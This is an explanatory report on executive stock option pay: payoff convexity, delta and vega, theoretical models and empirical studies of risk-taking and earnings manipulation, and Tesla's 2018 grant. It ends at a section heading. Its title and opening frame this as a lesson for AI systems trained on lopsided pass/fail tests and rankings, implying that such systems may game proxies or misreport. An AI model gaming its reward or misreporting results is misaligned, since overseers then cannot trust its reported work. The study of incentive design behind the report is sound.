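# Stock option pay, earnings manipulation and risk-taking, and what they show about AI agents rewarded on measurable outcomes

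## What is an executive stock option, and why does the shape of its payoff matter?

An executive stock option is the right to buy a company's share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. Companies grant options to chief executives and other senior managers as part of their pay, alongside salary, bonus and shares. If the share price rises above the strike price, the executive can buy at the strike price and keep the difference. If it falls below, the executive doesn't buy. The possible gain has no limit, but once the share price is below the strike price, the executive loses nothing more on the option if it falls further. By the late 1990s options were the largest part of American chief executives' pay, and economists have since studied whether they led executives to take more risk, manipulate the accounts or time the release of company news. Developers of artificial intelligence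 (AI) now face a version of the same design problem, because they train and judge many AI systems on pass/fail tests, rankings and business results, and those rewards can be just as lopsided.

### Why owners pay managers on the share price

Shareholders own a public company but hire other people to run it, and they can't see how well those people work. When profits fall, the board can't easily tell whether the chief executive passed up a good project, negotiated lazily or had bad luck. Economists call this the problem of hidden effort. A flat salary pays the same for careful work as for coasting, so owners look for a measure that they can observe and that good work tends to raise. For a listed company the obvious choice is the share price, which is public and in principle reflects the profits investors expect in future years as well as this year's.

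Executives may also be more cautious than shareholders would like. An investor with stakes in hundreds of companies loses little when one project fails. A chief executive has a salary, a reputation and often most of a personal fortune in a single firm, and may turn down a project that is a good bet on average because failure would hurt so much. Paying executives in shares encourages effort but makes them more cautious, because it ties even more of their wealth to the firm. Options are meant to encourage both effort and risk-taking by rewarding a rise in the share price without penalizing a fall, but a nervous executive may not take more risk in response.

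The share price is a proxy, a measurable quantity that owners reward in place of the goal they care about. It moves with interest rates and investor sentiment, which executives don't control. An executive can also raise it for a while without improving the company, for example by presenting flattering accounts or timing an announcement well.

### One grant from award to sale

Suppose a board grants its chief executive 1,000 options on a day when the share trades at $100, and sets the strike price at $100 too. This makes the options at-the-money. The strike price usually equals the share price on the day of the grant, as AP (2026) explained in its notes on chief executives' pay.

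The executive can't use the options until they vest. Vesting gives the executive full right to them and typically requires staying in the job for a set period. Three years has increasingly become the standard vesting period for share awards at large American companies, according to *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Benedict and Sayo, 2026). An executive who leaves earlier usually forfeits whatever has not vested.

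After vesting, the executive can exercise the options at any time until they expire, often ten years after the grant. If the share price is $150, the options are in the money, and the executive can pay $100,000 for shares worth $150,000, a gain of $50,000. Many companies let the executive skip the cash payment and receive fewer shares instead. The executive can then sell the shares and take the gain, or keep them and carry the same risk as any other shareholder. If the share price is $60, the options are underwater. Exercising them would mean paying $100 for a share that costs $60 in the market, so the executive waits for a recovery and, if none comes, lets the options expire.

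To compare the options with restricted stock, meaning shares that the executive owns outright once they vest, we need the options' value on the day of the grant. The standard Black–Scholes formula gives just under $41 per option for a share with 30 percent annual volatility, a 4 percent interest rate, no dividend and seven years until exercise. If we round that to $40, the 1,000 options are worth $40,000, the same as 400 restricted shares.

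| Share price at the end | 1,000 options, strike $100 | 400 restricted shares |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $100 | $0 | $40,000 |
| $150 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $200 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

The options pay more than the restricted stock only if the share price is above about $167, so they are not simply the more generous award. The two awards differ in the shape of their payoffs. If the price drops from $60 to $20, the holder of restricted stock loses another $16,000 and the holder of options loses nothing.

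This payoff is convex, meaning it gains more from a rise in the share price than it loses from an equal fall, so its average value grows with variance. If the share is certain to end at $100, the options pay nothing and the restricted shares are worth $40,000. If the share is equally likely to end at $50 or $150, its average price and the average value of the restricted shares stay the same, but the options pay $25,000 on average. If the gamble widens to $20 or $180, the average payoff of the options rises to $40,000. An executive who cared only about the average payoff would prefer the widest gamble available, even if it did nothing for the other shareholders.

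### Delta and vega

Researchers describe an executive's holdings with two numbers. Delta is the change in the executive's wealth when the share price rises by 1 percent. Vega is the change when the volatility of the share rises by 0.01, for example from 0.30 to 0.31, and it is the usual measure of how convex the pay is. Both come out of the Black–Scholes formula, as Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, set it out:

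- Value of one option = S × e^(−dT) × N(d₁) − X × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)
- Delta = n × e^(−dT) × N(d₁) × S × 0.01
- Vega = n × e^(−dT) × N′(d₁) × S × √T × 0.01

Here d₁ = [ln(S/X) + (r − d + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, X the strike price, T the expected years until exercise, r the risk-free interest rate, d the dividend yield, σ the volatility and n the number of options. N is the cumulative normal distribution (the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value), and N′ is the height of the bell curve at that value. For an executive with several grants, the total is the sum of the results for each grant. Carline and colleagues count only 70 percent of an option's remaining life as T, so they treat a new ten-year option as a seven-year one.

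Delta is 1 percent of the value of the shares under option, multiplied by a factor between zero and one that measures how closely the option's value follows the share price. Vega uses a different factor, which is large when the share price is near the strike price. That factor shrinks towards zero when the option is so far in-the-money that it behaves almost like a share, or so far underwater that it hardly responds to changes in the share price or its volatility.

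For the grant above, delta is about $770 and vega about $800. The 400 restricted shares have a delta of $400 and, on this measure, no vega. So the options also tie the executive's wealth to the share price almost twice as tightly as stock of the same value, which matters if the executive dislikes risk. In real portfolios, delta is larger relative to vega. In a sample of 8,191 company-years between 1999 and 2011, Carline and colleagues found an average delta of about $602,000 and an average vega of about $127,000, as one would expect if chief executives also hold ordinary shares and old options well in-the-money.

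### How the mix of pay changed

By the end of the 1990s, options made up about half of the total pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies (Shue and Townsend, 2017, *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*). Their use fell after 2005, when the accounting rule FAS 123R made companies record options as an expense at fair value. In the sample of Carline and colleagues, which extends well beyond the largest companies, options fell from 42 percent of chief executives' pay in 1999–2004 to 20 percent in 2006–2011, while restricted stock rose from 5 to 19 percent.

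The decline has continued. Hylas and Sine (2025) found in *Pulse on Pay* that 42 percent of S&P 500 companies still granted options to their chief executives, down from 68 percent in 2012. Options made up 13 percent of the average chief executive's long-term awards, and performance-vesting shares, which vest only if the company meets a stated target, made up 60 percent. The consultancy Pearl Meyer found a similar split among the first 100 S&P 500 companies to report in 2025: 60 percent performance-based equity, 24 percent restricted stock and 16 percent options. The 13 percent is a share of long-term awards only, while the "half" of the 1990s was a share of total pay, so the fall has been even steeper than from 50 to 13 percent.

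Convex pay has not declined in the same way. Shue and Townsend point out that a performance-vesting share pays nothing below some threshold and increasing amounts above it, much as an option does. Nearly 40 percent of equity awards already had performance conditions in 2008, and by Hylas and Sine's count, 95 percent of S&P 500 companies now use these shares. How convex an award is depends on where the target is set and how steeply the payout rises, which varies a lot between companies. Median pay for an S&P 500 chief executive was $17.7 million in 2025, and Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*, put the median stock award at $10.9 million, so a great deal of money still depends on clearing thresholds.

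### Tesla's 2018 grant

The best-known option grant of recent years combined both devices. In January 2018 Tesla granted its chief executive, Elon Musk, ten-year options on about 20.3 million shares at a strike price of $350.02. The award agreement, in Tesla's *Form S-8* (2026), divided them into twelve equal tranches. The first required Tesla's market value to reach $100 billion, and each later one required another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Each tranche also required Tesla to meet one more operational milestone from a list of sixteen, eight for revenue (from $20 billion to $175 billion a year) and eight for adjusted profit (from $1.5 billion to $14 billion).

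Some of the terms were written to stop an executive from hitting the targets without improving the company. Market value had to reach each milestone on both a six-month and a thirty-day average, so a brief spike was not enough. If Tesla bought another company for more than $1 billion, the remaining market-value milestones rose by the purchase price. Musk also had to hold the shares for five years after exercise. Other terms were looser. Once reached, a milestone counted permanently, even if market value later fell, and the adjusted profit figure excluded the cost of stock-based pay, including this award.

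By early 2023 Tesla had met all the milestones (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*). But a shareholder had sued, and in 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the grant. It held that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had not shown that the package, which the law firm Morris James (2026) puts at around $56 billion, was entirely fair to the company. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation because it was the wrong remedy, without deciding whether the package was fair (Gibson Dunn, 2025, *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*). The shareholder received nominal damages of $1.

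While the case was open, Tesla gave Musk 96 million restricted shares as an interim award. He forfeited them in April 2026, once he could exercise the options again, and exercised the options on 16 June 2026. Share splits had by then turned the grant into about 304 million options at $23.34, against a closing price that day of $404.66, a paper gain of roughly $115.9 billion according to the Korean newspaper Herald Business, in *머스크, 테슬라 스톡옵션 행사…의결권 20% 확보*. Tesla withheld about 17.5 million shares to cover the strike price. Musk (2026), in *Schedule 13G*, reported the other 286 million, which took his stake to 19.9 percent. He loses these shares if he leaves before January 2028, with a few exceptions such as death or dismissal without cause. His next award, from 2025, consists of performance-vesting shares rather than options, so Tesla too has moved with the trend.

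### Telling what pay causes from what causes pay

Tesla argued in its *2018 CEO Performance Award* that the grant had spurred Musk to deliver "transformative and unprecedented growth", with a return to shareholders of about 1,100 percent. The return was real, but it is unclear how much of it the options caused. A board is most likely to offer such a package when it already sees a chance of very fast growth, and Musk's existing stake gave him plenty of reason to pursue that growth anyway.

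Whatever determines pay may also cause the behaviour attributed to pay, a problem economists call endogeneity. Shue and Townsend give the standard example. A company with many risky but worthwhile projects may grant more options for that reason. Its executives then take more risk, and a researcher who only correlates option pay with risk can't tell whether the options or the projects caused it.

One way around this problem is to use a natural experiment, an outside event that changes pay for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. The 2005 accounting rule looks like one, since regulators did not write it in response to any particular company's risk-taking. But it affected every company at once, so a simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up other changes in those years, including the financial crisis.

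Difference-in-differences deals with that by comparing changes in two groups. Carline and colleagues sorted companies by how much the new expense would cut their earnings per share and treated those above the median as the exposed group. They then subtracted the other group's change from the exposed group's change, which removes anything that affected both equally. Options' share of chief executives' pay fell by 12.5 percentage points more at the exposed companies. The method assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, and it can't separate the effect of losing options from the effect of whatever companies granted in their place.

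An instrumental variable is a third quantity that changes pay and affects behaviour only through that change. Shue and Townsend used the predicted start of new option-grant cycles. Many boards fix the value of yearly option grants for a cycle of about two years, then raise it when a new cycle begins. If a chief executive's cycles began in 1990 and 1992, one would predict another in 1994, along with a jump in options. Shue and Townsend use the predicted year instead of the actual one because an executive might renegotiate early for reasons connected with the company's risk. If risk also jumps in the predicted years, the options are the likely cause, and dividing the jump in risk by the jump in options gives an estimate of the effect. This assumes that boards did not choose the length of a cycle because they foresaw a risky year at the end of it, which seems reasonable but cannot be proved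 from the data.

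## What does theory predict that option pay will do?

The idea that a lopsided claim rewards risk entered the study of companies through debt. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a company and asks lenders for $100 million. The entrepreneur keeps most of the gain if a long shot succeeds, while the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money.

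Their formal argument treats the shareholders of an indebted company as holders of an option. When the debt is due, they can pay it off and keep the company, or leave it to the lenders. Suppose the owner can choose between two projects with the same cost and total value, one with a wider spread of outcomes. An option is worth more when the spread is wider, so the shares are worth more under the riskier project. Total value is the same, so the lenders lose exactly what the shareholders gain. An owner who promises the safer project, sells the bonds and then switches takes money from the lenders. Lenders who expect this pay less for the bonds, so the owner bears the cost.

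Managers are usually too cautious, as the previous section explained. Smith and Stulz (1985), in *The Determinants of Firms' Hedging Policies*, asked why companies insure themselves against risks that their shareholders could easily diversify away. One answer is that a risk-averse manager whose wealth rises and falls with the company will hedge as much as possible, whether or not shareholders benefit. If her pay is convex in the company's value, she has a reason to leave some risk unhedged. The argument assumes that the manager can change the company's risk and that she can't sell or hedge the options herself.

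### One gamble and three pay packages

Suppose a share trades at 100 and the manager can take on a project that will move it to 130 or 50 with equal chance. The average is 90, so the project destroys value. She has 100 of wealth outside the company and log utility, meaning that her satisfaction is the natural logarithm of her wealth. Every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction, so losing a given amount lowers her satisfaction more than gaining it would raise it. For simplicity, any options expire as soon as the result is known.

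If she holds 10 options with a strike price of 100, refusing the project leaves her with 100 and a utility of 4.61. Accepting it leaves her with either 400 or 100, for an expected utility of 5.30. She accepts, because even the worse outcome leaves her with as much as refusing would.

If she holds 10 shares instead, she has 1,100 now and would have 1,400 or 600 after the project. Expected utility falls from 7.00 to 6.82, so she refuses. With 10 options at a strike price of 40, she has 700 now and would have 1,000 or 200. Expected utility falls by more, from 6.55 to 6.10, and she refuses again.

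If success instead took the share price to 160, the average would be 105, and shareholders with many other investments would want her to go ahead.

| Manager's holding | Utility if she refuses | Accepts 130 or 50 | Accepts 160 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 options, strike price 100 | 4.61 | 5.30 | 5.58 |
| 10 shares | 7.00 | 6.82 | 6.92 |
| 10 options, strike price 40 | 6.55 | 6.10 | 6.23 |

The values can be compared only within a row, because the three packages are worth different amounts. With the at-the-money options she accepts both projects, and with either of the other two packages she refuses both, so no package leads her to accept only the good one. Convex pay makes her more willing to accept a wide spread of outcomes in general, and she cares much less than shareholders do about the quality of the project.

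### Why options can also make a manager cautious

The third row is the surprising one, since those are options too. Ross (2004), in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness*, showed why it happens, and proved that no pay schedule makes every possible manager more willing to take risks. The reasoning fits in one formula. Let f(S) be the manager's wealth when the share price is S, and let A be her aversion to risk in her own wealth, which under log utility is 1 divided by that wealth. Her aversion to movements in the share price is then:

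A(f(S)) × f′(S) − f″(S) / f′(S)

Here f′ is the number of dollars she gains when the share price rises by a dollar, and f″ is how fast that number grows as the share price rises. The last term is the convexity effect, which lowers her risk aversion and is large when the share price is near the strike price. The term before it contains the magnification effect, which makes her dislike a move in the share price more when she gains or loses more dollars from it.

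The 10 options with a strike price of 40 are worth 600 at expiry if the share price stays at 100, the same as six shares, so the manager's total wealth is 700 with either holding. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes her wealth by 10 with the options but only 6 with the shares. Her aversion to share-price risk is therefore 10/700, or 0.0143, with the options and 6/700, or 0.0086, with the shares. The share price is too far above the strike price for the options' convexity to offset this, so the options make her two-thirds more averse than shares of the same value would.

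The formula also allows for the change in A as pay makes the manager richer. Under log utility, she becomes more tolerant of any given gamble. Ross raised the possibility that she could instead become less tolerant. Reviewing the theory in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, Billings, Moon and colleagues explained that a manager who has built up a fortune in options might want above all to protect it. This requires her risk aversion to rise with wealth, which is less usual in these models, though an executive may well behave that way if most of her fortune is concentrated in one company.

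The effect of options depends on the strike price and on what else the manager owns. With 10 options and 100 of other wealth, she accepts the bad project only if the strike price is above about 87. A manager who cared only about the average payoff would accept it at any strike price above 70. At a strike price of 80, she refuses the project if her other wealth is below 400 and accepts it if her other wealth is above 400. Researchers can see the strike price in company filings but usually can't see an executive's other wealth.

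Options that encourage a manager to take risks can start to discourage risk-taking as the share price rises. In Brisley's model, a manager who cannot exercise her options early may reject a risky project that would benefit shareholders once those options are so deep in the money that they behave almost like shares. The last column of the table gives an example. A board that keeps granting options at a successful company may therefore make its chief executive more cautious.

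### A manager who can choose any amount of risk

Carpenter's *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (2000) lets the manager adjust the risk of the company's assets continuously until her options expire, instead of giving her a single take-it-or-leave-it project. The manager is risk-averse and receives a fixed sum plus options on the assets. Her outside wealth is in riskless bonds, and she can't hedge the options.

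The manager's utility is flat from a share price of zero up to the strike price, since the options pay nothing there, and then rises along a curve. A straight line from the left end of the flat stretch to the point where it just touches the curve lies above her utility at every price in between. She therefore prefers a bet between the two ends of the line to a certain price in the middle, so she never aims for a middle price, and the option finishes either deep in the money or worthless.

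For the manager with 10 options at a strike price of 100, the line touches the curve at a share price of about 172. If she could place any fair bet with the company, she would take a 58 percent chance of 172 and a 42 percent chance of zero. With 20 options, the line touches at about 157, and she would bet on a 64 percent chance of 157. The standard deviation of the final share price would fall from about 85 to about 76, which is still a very large gamble compared with doing nothing. Doubling the grant therefore makes her gamble less. Carpenter proved the general result. *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides on the model, explains that more options expose the manager to more of the company's risk, and she offsets this by running the company more safely.

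The manager takes on more volatility as the assets lose value, without limit as their value approaches zero. When the assets have done well, she moves towards the volatility she would choose if the money were hers, and shortly before the options expire she may choose even less.

The model depends on the assumption that the manager cannot hedge. If she could privately sell off her exposure, the company's risk would no longer matter to her personally, so she would want as much volatility as possible and the model would have no solution. The model also assumes that she can choose the company's risk freely. A real chief executive can borrow more or buy a riskier business, but directors, lenders and credit-rating agencies react, so the model's extreme bets are best read as showing the direction in which she is pulled.

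Shue and Townsend argued that boards rarely choose convexity separately from exposure, because they mostly decide whether to grant more or fewer at-the-money options. Each extra option raises the value, delta and vega of the manager's holdings together. Higher vega encourages risk-taking, but higher delta makes a risk-averse manager dislike risk more. Extra options could therefore raise or lower risk-taking, and Shue and Townsend added that they could have no effect if directors watch the manager closely or the manager can hedge.

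Other economists have asked what pay is best when owners want both effort and sensible risk-taking. Frimor and Munk (2011) found that the ideal contract pays the manager for very bad outcomes as well as for good ones, since both are signs that she invested boldly. Few boards could defend paying for very bad outcomes. If such pay is ruled out, options come close to the ideal and shares do not, but options may lead to excessive risk, which a cap on pay can be important in restraining. Yu and Zhang, in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, found that the best contract protects the chief executive from losses after bad outcomes. Pay then rises at an increasing rate over the middle range and more slowly once results are very good. When they fitted their model to data on 1,707 chief executives, it explained actual contracts much better than a model that included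 only effort. Gustavo Manso's model of innovation, which the report takes up later, goes further by rewarding early failure.

### Effort moves to what the owner can measure

In all of these models, the manager affects the company's risk and the share price accurately reflects the result. But a manager can also respond to an incentive by trying to influence the measure itself. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee with several tasks and limited attention, whose employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. Pay is a fixed salary plus a constant amount for each unit of measured output.

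Suppose a chief executive can spend an hour on closing this year's sales or on training staff. Sales raise profit right away, but the benefits of training don't show up anywhere for years. If she finds the two equally tiring, even a tiny bonus on profit will lead her to spend every hour on sales, because only sales earn her more. A larger bonus makes her work longer hours on sales but does nothing for training. If the company needs both, the owners may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus.

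That last conclusion needs further assumptions. The executive must be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, or a flat salary would get nothing done. The tasks must compete for her attention; if training staff made selling easier, a bonus on sales would encourage training too. And the owners must be unable to measure training or to give it to someone else. Tying pay to the share price reduces the problem compared with a bonus on annual profit, since investors who notice good training will pay more for the shares. But investors can only price what they can see, and the executive has less reason to care about anything that will become visible after she has sold her shares.

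### Inflating profit when nobody is fooled

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) built a model in which managers inflate profits even though sophisticated investors see through the manipulation.

A company's profit has a lasting part and a temporary part, and investors see only the total, so higher profit this year raises their estimate of future profits and the share price. The manager can raise this year's profit by reducing next year's, for example by offering customers discounts to buy in December instead of January. Each dollar she adds this year reduces next year's profit by more than a dollar, and the loss per dollar grows as she adds more. She cares partly about today's share price and partly about the company's long-run value.

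Now suppose investors expect managers to add $5 million to profit in this way, so they subtract $5 million from every report. A company with true profit of $100 million reports $105 million, and investors value it correctly. If its manager honestly reported $100 million, investors would conclude that true profit was $95 million, and the share price would fall. So she borrows the $5 million even though it will cost the company, say, $6 million next year. She borrows until another dollar would cost her as much through later profits as it gains her through today's share price, and investors who know her incentives can work out that amount. Although they value the company correctly, the borrowing still costs it money every year. Every manager would be better off if all of them could commit to honest reports.

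The result would fail if investors could observe the borrowing, because they would then price each company on what it did and not on what they expect managers to do. It would also fail if this year's profit didn't help investors predict later profits, or if the manager didn't care about the current share price. Stein assumed that managers do care about it. Options and shares that vest soon are one reason they might, since an executive who is about to sell gains from a high price on the day of the sale and leaves the cost to whoever holds the shares next year.

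### The same pay induces effort and misreporting

Goldman and Slezak (2006), in *An equilibrium model of incentive contracts in the presence of information manipulation*, called stock-based pay a "double-edged sword". In their model, it leads the manager to work harder but also to spend the company's resources on making its performance look better than it is, and shareholders can't get the extra effort without some of the manipulation.

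A simplified model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A manager who doesn't mind risk receives a fraction s of the share price. Effort of e adds e to the company's value and is as unpleasant to her as losing e²/2, so she chooses e = s. Inflating the report by m adds m to the price at which she sells, costs her 2m² in expected penalties, and later costs the company m. She chooses m = s/4. A larger s therefore raises both effort and inflation. Investors may subtract the inflation they expect, as in Stein's model, but each extra dollar of it still raises her pay.

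The gains minus the costs come to 0.75s − 0.625s², which is highest when s is 0.6. If manipulation were impossible, the best value of s would be 1. Setting s to 1 when she can manipulate would leave a total gain of 0.125, compared with 0.225 at 0.6, so ignoring manipulation would lose almost half the benefit.

Tougher penalties don't always reduce manipulation, because they make stronger incentive pay safer for the board to use. If the expected penalty in this example rises from 0.75m² to m², the best s rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the manager's inflation of the report rises from 0.13 to 0.17.

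The case for tying pay less closely to reported results assumes that manipulation mainly wastes the company's money. But manipulation can also insure the manager against bad years. If she can make a bad year look better, she has less reason to work hard to avoid one. To get the same effort, the owners would then have to tie pay more closely to reported results. Guttman, Marinovic and Beyer (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, found that the best contract is convex even though the manager can distort reported earnings at a cost. In their model, she also knows how productive she is before the company hires her, and the owners don't.

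Theorists agree more that pay alone can't remove the problem. Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, showed that a contract based on reported earnings can't lead a manager both to maximize profit and to report it honestly. Part of the remedy therefore has to come from outside the pay contract, as in Povel and Strobl's model, where shareholders can influence how costly manipulation is for the manager.

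### Misreporting as a gamble

Most of these models treat manipulation as a way to raise the share price, at some cost. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, pointed out that manipulation is also a risk, since the price drops sharply if anyone finds out. They cited earlier estimates that a company's shares fall 9 to 10 percent on the day the US Securities and Exchange Commission announces an enforcement action, and that such actions reduce a company's market value by 38 percent on average. Misreporting also makes the company's true value harder to judge, which may make its shares more volatile even if nobody detects the misreporting.

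On this view, misreporting is another version of the earlier gamble. Suppose false accounts raise the share price from 100 to 130 if undetected and lower it to 50 if exposed. As before, the manager has log utility and 100 of outside wealth. The table gives the highest chance of detection at which she would still misreport, first if exposure only lowers the share price, and then if it also costs her 50 of her outside wealth in fines or lost earnings.

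| Manager's holding | No personal penalty | Loses 50 if caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 share | 33% | 17% |
| 10 shares | 28% | 26% |
| 10 options, strike price 40 | 22% | 19% |
| 10 options, strike price 100 | any chance short of certainty | 67% |

Going from one share to 10 raises her delta, which has opposite effects in the two columns. Without a penalty she becomes slightly more careful, because more of her wealth depends on the outcome. With a penalty she becomes bolder, because the gain on 10 shares is larger relative to the fixed fine. Armstrong and colleagues called these the risk effect and the reward effect of delta. Theory doesn't determine which is stronger, and they suggested that this may be why earlier studies of delta and misreporting disagreed.

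Higher vega only makes a manager more willing to misreport. At-the-money options have the highest vega in the table and make her by far the most willing to misreport in both columns. They are worth nothing if exercised at today's price, so she has nothing to lose on them if the share price falls, whereas a manager with deep in-the-money options has a good deal to lose.

These predictions depend on misreporting making the shares riskier. If a company used its accounts mainly to smooth out bad years, with little danger of exposure, the reward and risk effects of delta would work in the same direction and vega would have no effect on misreporting. Armstrong and colleagues thought the risky case was more realistic, and their tests, covered below, supported them. Vega predicted misreporting, and delta added nothing to the prediction once they accounted for vega.

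## Do executives with more options take more risk?

In theory, options can make an executive either bolder or more cautious, so economists have looked at what companies did after granting them. They usually measure risk by the volatility of the company's share price, because higher volatility makes options more valuable. They also look at borrowing, research spending and acquisitions, which managers control more directly.

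### Option pay and risk tend to go together

Guay (1999), in *The sensitivity of CEO wealth to equity risk*, found that options, unlike ordinary shares, make a chief executive's wealth significantly more sensitive to the company's risk. Share prices were also more volatile at companies where this sensitivity, called vega, was higher. But vega was higher at companies with more investment opportunities, and such companies are often risky however they pay their managers.

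Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) tried to allow for this in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*. At a given delta, chief executives with a higher vega put more money into research and less into buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business and borrowed more. The influence also ran the other way, since companies with riskier policies tended to give their executives more vega and less delta. To separate the two directions, Coles and colleagues had to assume that some things affect pay without affecting policy. In *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013) objected that it is hard to believe one of these assumptions, that the riskiness of a company's business has no effect on which projects it chooses.

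Sanders and Hambrick (2007) instead compared option pay with what companies did afterward. They picked 950 companies at random from three S&P indices and measured the share of the chief executive's pay that came from option grants over three years. They then measured spending on research, capital projects and acquisitions in the fourth year, and how far results in the fifth year departed from what the company's size, industry and recent performance would predict. According to a summary from BYU, Sanders's university, more option pay went with more investment and more extreme results, especially when high option pay and high investment came together.

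Among companies where options made up at least half of the chief executive's pay, 10.1 percent had extreme shareholder losses and 6.8 percent had extreme gains. Return on assets followed the same pattern, with extreme losses at 6.9 percent and extreme gains at 3.9 percent. Where options made up 20 percent of pay or less, extreme shareholder gains outnumbered extreme losses. Sanders and Hambrick concluded that option-heavy chief executives chose long shots and gave little thought to what would happen if those bets failed.

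The losses in year five can't have caused the option grants in years one to three. But a board that foresaw a risky few years might have granted more options, and companies that rely on options may differ in ways the predictions missed. The number of big gains and losses doesn't determine the average return, because one share price that triples makes up for several that halve.

Boards adjust pay to a company's circumstances. When a company's assets lose value, its board tends to strengthen risk-taking incentives, mainly through options, according to Mays Business School's *When Asset Values Drop* (2025), a summary of research by Xiao Cen and three co-authors. Gormley and colleagues found that after legal risk rose, boards instead granted pay with less vega and less delta. A simple correlation between options and risk-taking could therefore overstate or understate the effect of options, depending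 on why each board acted.

### What happened when options rose on schedule

Shue and Townsend tried to avoid this problem with two instruments, using data on chief executives of S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2010.

The first, described earlier, is the predicted start of a new cycle of option grants. The prediction is usually right, because 90 percent of cycles are as long as the one before. In predicted first years, the value of new options rose by about 15 percent more than in other years.

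The second instrument compares two kinds of grant plan. Fixed-value plans, which have the cycles used in the first test, keep the value of each grant constant, while fixed-number plans keep the number of options constant. Suppose two chief executives each receive 28,128 at-the-money options worth $1 million, and both share prices then rise by 20 percent. The one on a fixed-number plan next receives another 28,128 options, now worth $1.2 million, because the value of an at-the-money option rises in proportion to the share price. The one on a fixed-value plan receives 23,440 options, still worth $1 million. Part of any rise in a share price comes from the whole industry, so when an industry does well, executives on fixed-number plans get a larger increase in the value of their grants for reasons unconnected with their own decisions. If volatility also rises more at their companies, the options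 are the likely cause.

The two instruments produced similar estimates. A 10 percent increase in the value of new options raised share-price volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. This is the net effect of granting more options, including any extra caution from the higher delta.

Much of the increase in volatility came from borrowing. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debt of $20 million, so its shares are worth $80 million. If the assets lose $10 million, the shares fall by 12.5 percent. If the company first borrows another $20 million to buy back shares, the same loss cuts the value of the remaining shares by 16.7 percent, though the business itself is no riskier. Shue and Townsend found that 10 percent more options raised book debt by about 1.3 percent. They described borrowing as the main reason for the extra volatility, but they estimated that it explains only 45 or 46 percent.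 Their estimates of the effects on investment were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The rest of the increase is unexplained, though some of it could come from riskier projects that cost no more than safe ones and so don't show up in spending totals.

Other events at the start of a new cycle, such as a product launch, could also affect volatility. But companies made no more product announcements in predicted first years than in other years, and volatility rose significantly only in the predicted first years when option pay also rose. The second instrument could mislead if companies with fixed-number plans react more strongly to their industry. Shue and Townsend checked years in which the same executives were on neither plan, and found that the two groups reacted alike. Gormley and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version, objected that boards may choose the type and length of a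 plan with its consequences in mind. The checks make this a less likely explanation for the results, but they can't exclude it.

The effect was three to five times larger when the new grant was large relative to the options the executive already held, which fits the theory that a big existing stake makes a manager more careful. Billings and colleagues pointed out that earlier work mostly showed that option pay and risk rise together, and seldom examined how the relationship changes as options accumulate. Shue and Townsend's estimates come from grant increases of 10 to 15 percent, so they may not hold when a board doubles or triples a grant. Volatility and borrowing also did not rise across large public companies as a whole in this period, despite the growth of option pay in the 1990s. Shue and Townsend suggested that other forces may have pushed executives towards caution while options encouraged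 them to take risks.

### When a company's risk changes unexpectedly

Another approach is to hold pay fixed and compare how executives with different holdings respond to the same surprise. In the mid-1990s, Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, made it harder for an outside bidder to take over a company against its managers' wishes, so managers had less reason to fear losing their jobs if the company underperformed. *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation* (Low, 2009) found that managers responded by cutting their companies' risk by 6 percent, mostly at companies whose chief executives had a low vega. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at those companies at more than 10 percent. The extra caution also reduced the companies' value.

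Gormley and colleagues studied companies whose workers had already been exposed to a chemical that the US government then listed as a carcinogen. A listing raises the chance of large lawsuits and costly regulation. Gormley and Matsa had earlier estimated a typical liability at about 5 percent of a company's assets. The sample contains 143 companies in exposed industries, affected by listings in five different years between 1985 and 2004, and 341 comparison companies. Before the listings, the two groups were similar in size, profitability, volatility and pay.

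The design works because an executive's holdings change slowly. Boards cut the vega of new grants soon after a listing, and chief executives exercised over $1 million more in options than their counterparts elsewhere. Even so, the vega of their total holdings didn't fall by a statistically significant amount until the sixth year. For the first few years, these executives were responding to the new danger mostly with incentives they already had, which the danger could not have caused.

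The variance of the share price (the square of volatility) rose by about 0.10 at exposed companies, against a sample average of 0.23. Where the chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, or about $121,000, it rose by a further 0.05. These executives did less to offset the new risk:

- They made smaller cuts in research spending.
- They built up less cash.
- They were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a company in an unrelated business.
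- They reduced debt by less, although this result was no longer significant once Gormley and colleagues controlled for other company characteristics.

Higher delta had the opposite effect on cash and debt, as the theory predicts for a risk-averse manager.

Gormley and colleagues could not rule out that bolder people choose jobs that pay in options, but their results held after controlling for the executive's age and tenure and the company's financial strength. The exposure data also cover whole industries, so some companies counted as exposed may never have used the chemical, which probably makes the estimates too small. The results support the claim that options make executives less inclined to reduce risk, but not the broader claim that options lead them to seek out new gambles.

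### Bank pay before the 2008 crisis

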